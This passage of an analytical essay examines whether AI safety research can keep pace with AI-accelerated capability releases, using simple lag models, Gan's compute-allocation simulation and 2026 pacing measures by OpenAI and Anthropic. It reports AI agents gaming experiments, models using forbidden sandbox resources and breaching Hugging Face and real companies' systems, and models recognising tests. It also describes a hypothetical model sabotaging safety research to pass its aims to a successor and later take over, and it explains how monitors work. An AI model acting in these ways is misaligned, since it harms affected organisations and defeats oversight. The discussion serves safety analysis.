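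Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in automated research will also be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers would not expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model what is being tested. Because agents produce so much work, reviewers have less time for each result.

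Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing methods would have. They also hope that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to do the fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues object that if people cannot judge performance on a fuzzy task, they cannot confirm that skill has carried over from an easier task. The two groups disagree mainly about future agents, since both accept that people can still follow most of what current agents do.

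Using more AI to check AI partly works. A monitor in the August study flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents were not good enough at locating where an experiment had been gamed.

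### AI help for capability research

Capability research has more crisp tasks than safety research, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become better at programming or mathematics. AI may therefore shorten T more than L. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that agents already automate a large amount of AI research at leading companies.

METR's study of Anthropic suggests that, with AI's help, the company's internal models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Its safety work would have to speed up by the same factor to stay the same number of model generations behind.

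Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually strong score to more computing power and investment.

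Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, seemed to contradict this in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or they may be based on different standards. The October account is more informative because it includes measurements.

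Writing code faster does little to speed up capability or safety research while other steps remain slow, if Google's October findings are typical. If Anthropic's experience is typical, capability research is already speeding up. There is no comparable measurement for safety research. The experiments above timed parts of a safety response, but none timed the whole process from discovering a fault to releasing a corrected model.

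### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software security is a large real-world example of AI speeding up only part of a process. Anthropic uses Claude to find security flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and Openwall (2026), a security group, quoted an earlier version.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
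|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws fixed doubled while the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day, while the number reported rose by about 21 a day. At that rate of fixing, the November backlog alone would take almost four years to clear. It could take less time, since some flaws are too minor to fix and maintainers may get faster. The November count also leaves out duplicates that earlier totals included, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

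Many possible flaws are still waiting for review before they can be reported to maintainers. Claude had flagged 37,966 by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and that many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, so the people who have to write the fixes also have to do some of the reviewing.

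Some of that work is separating serious flaws from minor ones. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of five flaws reported in the curl project, only one was a real vulnerability. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also questioned Anthropic's records because its dashboard counted 421 fixes while its detailed ledger showed 202. The counts may differ because the ledger omits details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

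Delay also wastes some discoveries. Garrity found that 18 flaws had already been fixed before Anthropic reported them. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to respond.

An AI company has an advantage over these maintainers when the fault is in its own model, because it can pay for the repair and decide when to release the result. It can also have agents try many repairs at once, as in the August study. But people still have to decide whether the repair is good enough, and METR took 67 days to review one part of Anthropic's August risk report.

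## Models and arguments about catching up when releases speed up

How much AI agents can shorten the safety lag depends on how much of the safety response is parallel work and how much is serial. Parallel work consists of tasks that people or agents can do at the same time. For example, a company with ten times as many researchers can run ten times as many experiments at once. Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another, so extra workers don't shorten it. A review in which each question depends on the last answer would take that company about as long as before.

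### The arithmetic of serial work

Let S be the months of serial work in a safety response, and P the months today's workforce would need for the parallel work. If labour grows k-fold, the safety lag is L = S + P/k.

Suppose S is 4 months, P is 8 months and a new generation arrives every 12 months. The lag L is then 12 months, so each response is ready just as the next generation arrives. If AI then multiplies the labour by ten and releases become ten times as frequent, the lag falls to 4 + 8/10, or 4.8 months, while the release interval T falls to 1.2 months. L/T rises from one to four, so safety work is three generations further behind even though it is 2.5 times as fast.

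If releases become g times as frequent, safety work can catch up only if S + P/k ≤ T/g. Unlimited labour would reduce P/k to zero but leave S unchanged. In the example, no amount of labour is enough once releases are more than three times as frequent as before.

The limit is looser if AI also speeds up the serial steps, for example by running each experiment faster or needing fewer rounds. If serial steps become j times as fast, the condition becomes S/j + P/k ≤ T/g. The table shows several combinations.

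| Release frequency | Labour (k) | Speed of serial steps (j) | L in months | T in months | L/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Tenfold | 100 | 1 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tenfold | 100 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Increasing labour from ten times to a hundred times helps very little by itself, but it helps a lot once the serial steps are faster too.

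These numbers are invented, and a tenfold increase is far larger than any measured so far. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. In the example, that would shorten T to 6.3 months, and safety work could keep up with about 3.5 times the labour, without speeding up its serial steps.

### Capability research has serial steps too

The example takes the speed of releases as given, but capability research also has steps that must happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) illustrates this with a robot factory. Adding engineers, however many, will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. In AI research, some calculations in a training run need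 the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run.

Economists' usual models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell adds a limit that depends on how well the tools can divide, coordinate and recombine the work. If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecast of an explosion in AI progress still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

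The same split applies to the release interval. Suppose a new generation also takes 12 months, of which only one is serial. With ten times the labour on both sides, T falls to 2.1 months and L to 4.8, so L/T is 2.3 instead of 4. With unlimited labour, it approaches 4. If capability research also had four serial months, L/T would stay at 1 however much labour AI added. Whether L/T rises here therefore depends on whether safety work is more serial than capability work.

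Nobody seems to have measured whether safety work can catch up when releases speed up. Large training runs take a long time, while the agents that repaired known faults in small models needed only about 30 minutes of training per attempt. But safety researchers have to wait for people to judge results more often than capability researchers do. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that difficulty judging results also slows the automation of capability research, and that companies have a commercial reason to solve this problem. The solutions could still come after faster AI research has used up most of the time for safety work.

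Better judgement about which experiments to run, often called research taste, could shorten serial work by reducing the number of rounds of experiments. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, helped build a model of this effect. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalled that unlimited coding labour alone would speed up software research about 15-fold in the model. Beyond that, researchers would be limited by their computing power for running experiments and their taste in choosing them. Improving taste makes every experiment more valuable, so Lifland expects it to contribute most to any very fast takeoff.

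Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurements of taste into that model. They estimate that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch's capability index, compared with about 8 under one of the model's existing sets of assumptions. With this change, better taste alone keeps AI research accelerating in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. Better taste would also help safety researchers, though perhaps less, because their experiments less often produce a quick score.

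### Learning from survivable failures

The optimistic case is that developers learn from each failure, and that models improve gradually enough for the lessons to carry over. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes this case in *Alignment is not solved*, written after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Leike had been nervous earlier that year, when heavily trained reasoning models were cheating on tests and deceiving users. But in automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than the Claude 4 models released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 better still.

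Fairly simple changes to the training data produced much of the improvement. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and the model became less suspicious and behaved better. Leike thinks the move to fully automated safety research will also be gradual, so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. They also only need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to help align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

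Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI safety job in December 2025, believes of alignment that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Garriga-Alonso argues that no single model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need enormous investment, improve slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly. An aligned model can also help align the next one, which is less capable than its overseer for most of its training. If this works every time, developers never have to supervise a model far more capable than any they have already aligned.

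David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, has also become more optimistic. In January 2026, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

The events of 2026 support part of this argument. The share of sandbox tests in which Anthropic's models used forbidden resources fell from 39% to 3% in five months. But fixing the failures in one set of tests did not prevent a different kind of failure. Leike had reported that harmful behaviour in an earlier set of agent tests fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, yet later Claude models broke into real companies' systems.

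The number of corrections developers can make also depends on how many model generations the safety lag spans. Suppose failures stop being survivable ten generations from now, and each round of correction has to finish before the next begins. Developers can finish ten rounds if the lag is one generation, but only two if it is four. Small steps between models make each correction easier, but they don't guarantee enough corrections.

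Researchers also disagree about whether the gaps between successive models are staying small. In the discussion of his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that exponential progress makes these gaps grow. A researcher who had worked on Epoch's index replied that the index has risen in a roughly straight line over time, which suggests steady gaps. The answer depends on the unit used to measure them. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling, each doubling adds more hours than the last, even if every doubling is equally hard for an overseer to keep up with.

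Hubinger's main worry was that a misaligned model could sabotage the research used to align its successor. The misaligned model wouldn't need to be able to take over itself, because it could pass its aims on to a stronger model. Hubinger agreed that using each model to align the next was the main hope, but said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to find alignment problems.

Leike also accepts that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce. Anthropic's research on tasks where people struggle to judge the answers made little progress in 2025.

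### Automated researchers and a jump within a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a plan for the harder stage in the 2024 essay *Superalignment*. Researchers would first align models somewhat more capable than themselves, using several methods at once. For example, an AI assistant could point to a suspicious line in a million lines of code, so a person would only have to check that line. Researchers would also study whether a model trained to be honest on easy questions stays honest on questions whose answers people cannot check. Once they trusted these models, they could have millions of copies work on aligning much stronger ones.

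The strongest form of this argument concerns both j and k. Automated researchers would be numerous, and they might also be better than the best human researchers, so they could pursue fewer approaches that fail. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable and that good experimental results are still easy to find.

The main danger in this plan is speed. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, with a decade or more of research progress in that time. This is close to the tenfold case in the table. Current methods, which depend on people understanding what a model does, could go from working well to failing within months. The new models might have different architectures and no longer reason in words, so defences built for older ones might not transfer. The first serious failure could also be catastrophic.

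Aschenbrenner therefore wants companies to be ready to give alignment a large share of their computing power, and to delay the next training run if necessary. Strong security and monitoring would give them some room for error. Companies would also need trustworthy ways to measure alignment to know whether the automated researchers have succeeded.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to supervise AI have worked better than expected. But Greenblatt thinks many methods will start to break down once models are far more capable than people.

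### Problems that need years

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the clearest case for a large S. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

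If advanced AI is 26 years away, the 25 years of serial work leave one year of slack. A project that completed all 900 person-years of parallel work but brought the AI two years closer would leave only 24 years for the serial work. Soares uses this example to reject the common defence that a project helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

Soares expects finding the right concepts to be the slow part of alignment research. Einstein's general relativity took years of concentrated thought. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation of researchers then replaces. If alignment needs three such replacements, a large budget near the end will not produce them. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people than finding new concepts, and most alignment work falls somewhere between the two.

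Readers objected that engineering is less serial than theory, and that technology advances quickly in wartime. One reply was that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, so someone must first work out how to approach it. Another reader proposed aiming for "alignment escape velocity", where developers use each aligned model to work out how to align the next one before anyone builds it. For this to happen, L/T in the arithmetic above would have to stay below one.

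The weakest part of the example is its 25-year figure, which is based on how long humans take. A new generation of people needs decades to grow up and train, but Trammell notes that a new copy of an AI can start with everything the last one knew. Automated research could therefore greatly shorten this kind of serial work. However, copies also share blind spots, so more of them may not provide the fresh point of view that a new generation does. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

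### Failures that nobody notices in time

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people are good at fixing problems they can see, so humanity probably survives if trial and error works for AI alignment. He concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails.

Two such cases are a sudden jump in capability and a model that deliberately hides its aims. But ordinary incentives can hide problems too. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, and the executive sees an improvement. Wentworth thinks that training on human approval hides an AI model's faults in the same way.

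People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly. Nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, so people find out only after the plans have been widely shared. Some harms also take too long to appear for tests to catch them. Leaded petrol made engines run better, but a test would have had to last decades to show how it harmed people.

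To cover these cases, the formula for L must also include D, the time before anyone notices the problem, so that L = D + S/j + P/k. Adding researchers shortens D only if they know what to look for, and a problem that takes a year of use to appear will take a year however many researchers there are. Anthropic's incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for at least six months. At the tenfold pace in the example, five new generations would have arrived in that time.

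Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived, and replies that twentieth-century organisations did not have the power to wipe out humanity. This is a good reason to expect higher stakes from more capable AI, but it doesn't show that most alignment problems will stay hidden.

The scenario *AI 2027* describes a failure that people notice only years after they could have corrected it. A misaligned AI stays inside the company that made it, because escaping would cut it off from most of the computing power. It sabotages the company's safety research so that its successor will serve its own aims. Lifland told AXRP that the story's point of no return is in late 2027. Life still looks fine for most people in 2028 and 2029, and the AI takes over openly only in 2030.

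Lifland presents this as a plausible story, without claiming that its details are right. The forecasting team has also become less confident that AI will reach the scenario's milestones by 2027, partly because its original model overestimated how much automation would speed up research. A takeover might also be harder if several companies were at a similar level, since their AIs could monitor one another. But if the AIs were all misaligned, they might cooperate instead.

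The work on Soares's problem is too slow to finish in time, while Wentworth's and Lifland's problems can be fixed quickly once somebody notices them. More time between model generations helps with all three, but to find hidden failures, companies also have to use that time to look in the right places.

### Whether safety work must wait for the capable model

Some of the lag would be unavoidable if safety researchers could learn little until a capable model existed. Amodei made this argument about the models of 2023, which could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. Amodei compared slowing down to study their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei thinks the models of 2026 are very different, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

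The bacteria argument is fairly convincing about particular failures, since researchers could not have learned from weaker models how Mythos 5 would justify attacking a real person's software project. It is much less convincing about general methods. Preference training is a strong counterexample, because OpenAI began developing it on simple game-playing agents almost three years before GPT-3.

If researchers finish a fraction *a* of the serial work before the new model appears, only (1 − *a*)S remains. In the tenfold case, they would have to finish 90% in advance to keep the lag at one generation, or 70% if all the parallel work were ready too. Each month of work done in advance shortens the lag by a month, whereas extra labour can shorten only the parallel part.

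Aschenbrenner suggests planting faults in models and testing whether safety training removes them, so that developers see each kind of failure in the laboratory first. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes beyond technical research and recommends starting early on AI tools for collective decisions and on new institutions.

Soares replies to an imaginary researcher who wants to build capable models sooner so that there is something real to study. He argues that interest and funding might well grow near the end, but that waiting until then would leave little time for serial work, which has to be done in sequence. One reader reframed the choice as finding the level of capability that teaches researchers the most for the time it takes. Amodei and Soares disagree about where that level was in 2023. But if Amodei is right about today's models, developers have less reason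 to build stronger ones just to learn about alignment.

### The safety tax

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, describes the problem in terms of a safety tax, the amount people must invest in safety to stay safe. That amount depends on how powerful the technology is and how confident they want to be. Whether they can invest that much depends on how well they can advance capabilities, advance safety, and coordinate so that nobody neglects safety.

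AI could help people do safety research and negotiate treaties, whereas most technologies, such as solar panels, hardly affect either ability. The tax therefore changes as AI improves, and it depends on the order in which AI learns to do different kinds of research.

The share of research effort a company needs to devote to safety depends on which kind of research automation speeds up more. Suppose it needs one unit of safety progress for every four units of capability progress. If both kinds of research are equally productive, it has to devote 20% of its research effort to safety. If automation makes capability research four times as productive as safety research, that share rises to 50%. If automation instead makes safety research four times as productive as capability research, the share falls to about 6%.

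Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Earlier systems have fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe, because the companies still control the computers and can watch for trouble. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers may have good theories and a lot of practice, and AI should be able to automate most fields well. In between, AI may be excellent at some kinds of research and poor at others. It is likely to get good at capability research first, because the results are easier to measure.

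This is a rough picture rather than a numerical forecast, and Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in it. The tax would peak lower if safety research turned out to be easier to automate. It might not fall afterwards if new kinds of AI made the old methods obsolete, or if AI remained bad at questions that nobody can test directly. Better coordination could also make a high tax manageable, provided that AI helped with coordination before the peak.

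### Dividing computing power between safety and capability

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed model. It covers one company during a takeoff, from the point where AI can replace its programmers to the point where AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the company devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months.

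Each part of the model has its own rule:

- Capability grows in proportion to the square root of the computing power spent on it, and more capable models do research faster. Halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months, because the company has more computing power by then.
- Safety knowledge N grows each month in proportion to ½ + ½√(u/0.05), where u is the share of computing power spent on safety. Half of the learning at the normal 5% share needs no dedicated computing power, since the company can learn from models already in use.
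- The monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is [h(F) + q(F) × v]e^(−N). Here F is the level of capability and v is how fast it is rising. The term h is the risk of running a model at that level for a month, and q is the risk that comes with each step up.

At the normal safety share, knowledge halves the risk about every eight months. Tripling the share to 15% speeds up learning by only about 37%. As in the serial model, extra resources help in Gan's model, but some of the learning mostly takes time.

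Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. A regulator then tries to reduce this chance while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each capability can be delayed. The main case lets customers lose about 2.1 months of average service. If the company uses what it withholds from customers for safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the chance starts at 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

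Taking computing power from capability research as well lowers the main result by less than one more percentage point. Moving a small amount of computing power from research to safety removes 25% more risk than moving the same amount from customers, since a slower takeoff leaves more time for learning. But customers also lose 68% more service, because they wait longer for better models and for research to free up computing power.

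This preference for taking from customers depends on several assumptions:

- Customers must be able to use much of the computing power that becomes free after the takeoff. If they can use less than 63.5% of the total, capability research is the cheaper source.
- Capability research must not already dominate. The answer reverses when it takes more than 64% of computing power, and Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, which put at least 73% of such spending outside paying customers.
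- The sacrifice must be fairly small. If customers may lose about a third of their service during the takeoff, research becomes the cheaper source whatever happens afterwards.

If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan estimates, the extra time spent running dangerous models in a slower takeoff adds more risk than the extra learning removes. Slowing capability research is then no safer than taking the same computing power from customers.

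The model also provides a test of the bacteria argument. Gan finds that safety's share should be largest relative to customers' share early on, because early knowledge reduces all later risk. This could reverse only if safety work became more than 3.16 times as productive between the start and end of the takeoff, which would require early models to be much less useful to study than later ones. Amodei thinks the models of 2026 are already very informative, so both arguments favour doing a lot of safety work now.

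The results are less useful as forecasts, because Gan chose many of the inputs or took them from other people's judgements. In the main case, knowledge keeps its full value as models improve, although interpretability findings often need new work on each model. Gan also assumes that danger ends when the takeoff does, that there is only one company, and that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research. Preference training was both, which made it hard to classify. Gan finds that such overlap increases the downside of committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how the research will turn out.

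### Why the past may be a poor guide

People did the safety research that caught up with GPT-3, and the model could not interfere with their work. Automated research may change both conditions. If a company uses one generation of AI to align the next, a flaw in the older model can carry over to the newer one. The company could then finish its safety work on schedule and still have a misaligned model.

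Faster releases also leave less time for ordinary use to reveal problems. OpenAI noticed flattery in GPT-4o within days because hundreds of millions of people used the model and the fault was easy to see. Problems that are rare or develop slowly take longer to find. If a company replaces each model after six weeks, it may miss faults that a year of use would have revealed, and the next model may inherit them.

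Late fixes are also riskier than they used to be. GPT-3's failures were mostly false or offensive text, so a 20-month lag did limited damage. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concludes that more capable models have become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Because the next mistake could do much more harm, a long record of surviving late fixes is weaker evidence that future delays will be safe.

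Historical lags could make safety work's prospects of catching up look worse than they are, because they include the time human researchers need for sleep, training and meetings. AI agents can share code and results immediately, so some work that used to be done one step at a time may take hours.

We also can't tell from past lags how much of the time was serial. A 20-month response might include two months of unavoidable waiting or 15, and much more labour would shorten the first far more than the second. Trammell proposes an experiment that could help, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when adding more agents stops helping. The suggested problem is training a small language model more efficiently. Repeating the experiment on a safety problem would show whether extra agents stop helping sooner in safety research.

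## Adding time between generations: commitments, proposals and simulations

Extra researchers and AI agents can shorten the safety lag, L, only as far as the serial steps allow. Safety work can also catch up through pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains to lengthen T, the time between generations. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried pacing in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time, and both have called for limits across the industry.

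### Four ways to slow down

| Measure | What it slows | What it leaves time for | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying training | The arrival of a stronger model, inside the company as well as outside | Securing the training environment and improving monitoring before the model exists | Other research, and further training of existing models |
| Delaying release | Public access | Outside testing and jailbreak defences | The company's own use of the model, including for research |
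| A waiting period before the model may help with AI research | The model's contribution to its successors | Checking whether the model can be trusted with research | Sales to customers, and research with older models |
| A cap on computing power for research | All capability research | Any safety work, for as long as the cap lasts | Service to customers, and safety research if the cap exempts it |

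Delaying release does the least to reduce risks inside the company. OpenAI's agents, for example, breached Hugging Face during an internal test. A waiting period directly addresses one internal risk, that a model will pass a flaw on to its successor, by giving testers a chance to find the flaw first.

A research cap is the broadest measure, but it adds less time between generations if the total supply of computing power is growing quickly, as in Gan's simulation.

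### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed each type of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release.

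A second problem arose while this work was under way. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risk.

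OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring. Small classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

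On 28 August, 39 days after tracing the breach to its own agents, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer than the others. It released Astra in early September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test based on the breach. When given very hard hacking tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while OpenAI saw no attempts from Astra. The pause cannot explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, and Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

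These delays gave safety staff several extra weeks, but Astra still arrived only about two months after GPT-5.6, less than half of a 130-day generation.

OpenAI slowed down again in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to concentrate on safety, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

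OpenAI and Anthropic also staggered the releases of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 at the US government's request. A staggered release delays only public access, but it lets a small group look for flaws before most people can exploit them. Private testers did this kind of testing on GPT-5.6.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, its chief executive announced three further measures.

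The first was to delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. It is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects and setting up computing systems that make model weights harder to steal. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

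Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop stronger ones. The third measure is a hold on releases, and press accounts differ on how far it goes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company postponed some launches because safeguards against misuse were too weak.

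Six weeks could matter a lot at Anthropic's pace. Its internal models recently gained five index points every 63 days, and adding six weeks to one such interval would make it 105 days. That is almost exactly the time between AISI's July incident and the release of the better-behaved Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic can improve its existing base models through post-training while it waits, so the interval between generations may grow by much less than six weeks.

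Fourteen days include ten working days. If outside testers got the whole period, that would be an improvement on the three working days AISI had to test Claude Opus 4.6, but it is half of what the European Union's code of practice recommends.

### Proposals for the whole industry

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a public letter, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not propose a particular speed limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country or worldwide.

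Amodei's September essay called for an actual slowdown. Amodei gave two reasons, the faster progress that AI's help with research had brought since the summer, and the Hugging Face breach. A more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, Amodei warned. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
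2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI had also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

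The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the second step into an outline for legislation. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider limits on the pace of progress. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

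The wider limits would be based on capability instead of time. The government could block the training or use of a model above a certain capability level until the company had improved its safety and security to match.

OpenAI proposed its own version of capability limits on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for a cap on how far superintelligence may exceed people. AI companies would agree on the thresholds among themselves and raise them as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next word. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better prediction. Diario TI points out that the essay does not say where the first threshold should be or who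 would enforce it. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged.

A waiting period adds a fixed amount of time whether or not the safety work is finished, while a threshold adds as much time as the work needs but requires somebody to judge when the evidence is good enough. METR agreed with the low risk rating in Anthropic's August risk report but found the reasoning inadequate, which shows how hard that judgement is.

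### How much time the simulations add

The AI Futures Project has simulated three of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median delays:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

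Lifland gives a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low.

The results for the longer waiting period rest on two generous assumptions, that the rule begins in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might make a series of small upgrades, none of which triggers the wait, and use each one for research immediately.

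All the figures are also medians from wide ranges of outcomes, and they depend on an uncertain forecast of what would happen without the rule. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal noted that its forecasters' median dates for automating coding alone ranged from 2027 to 2030.

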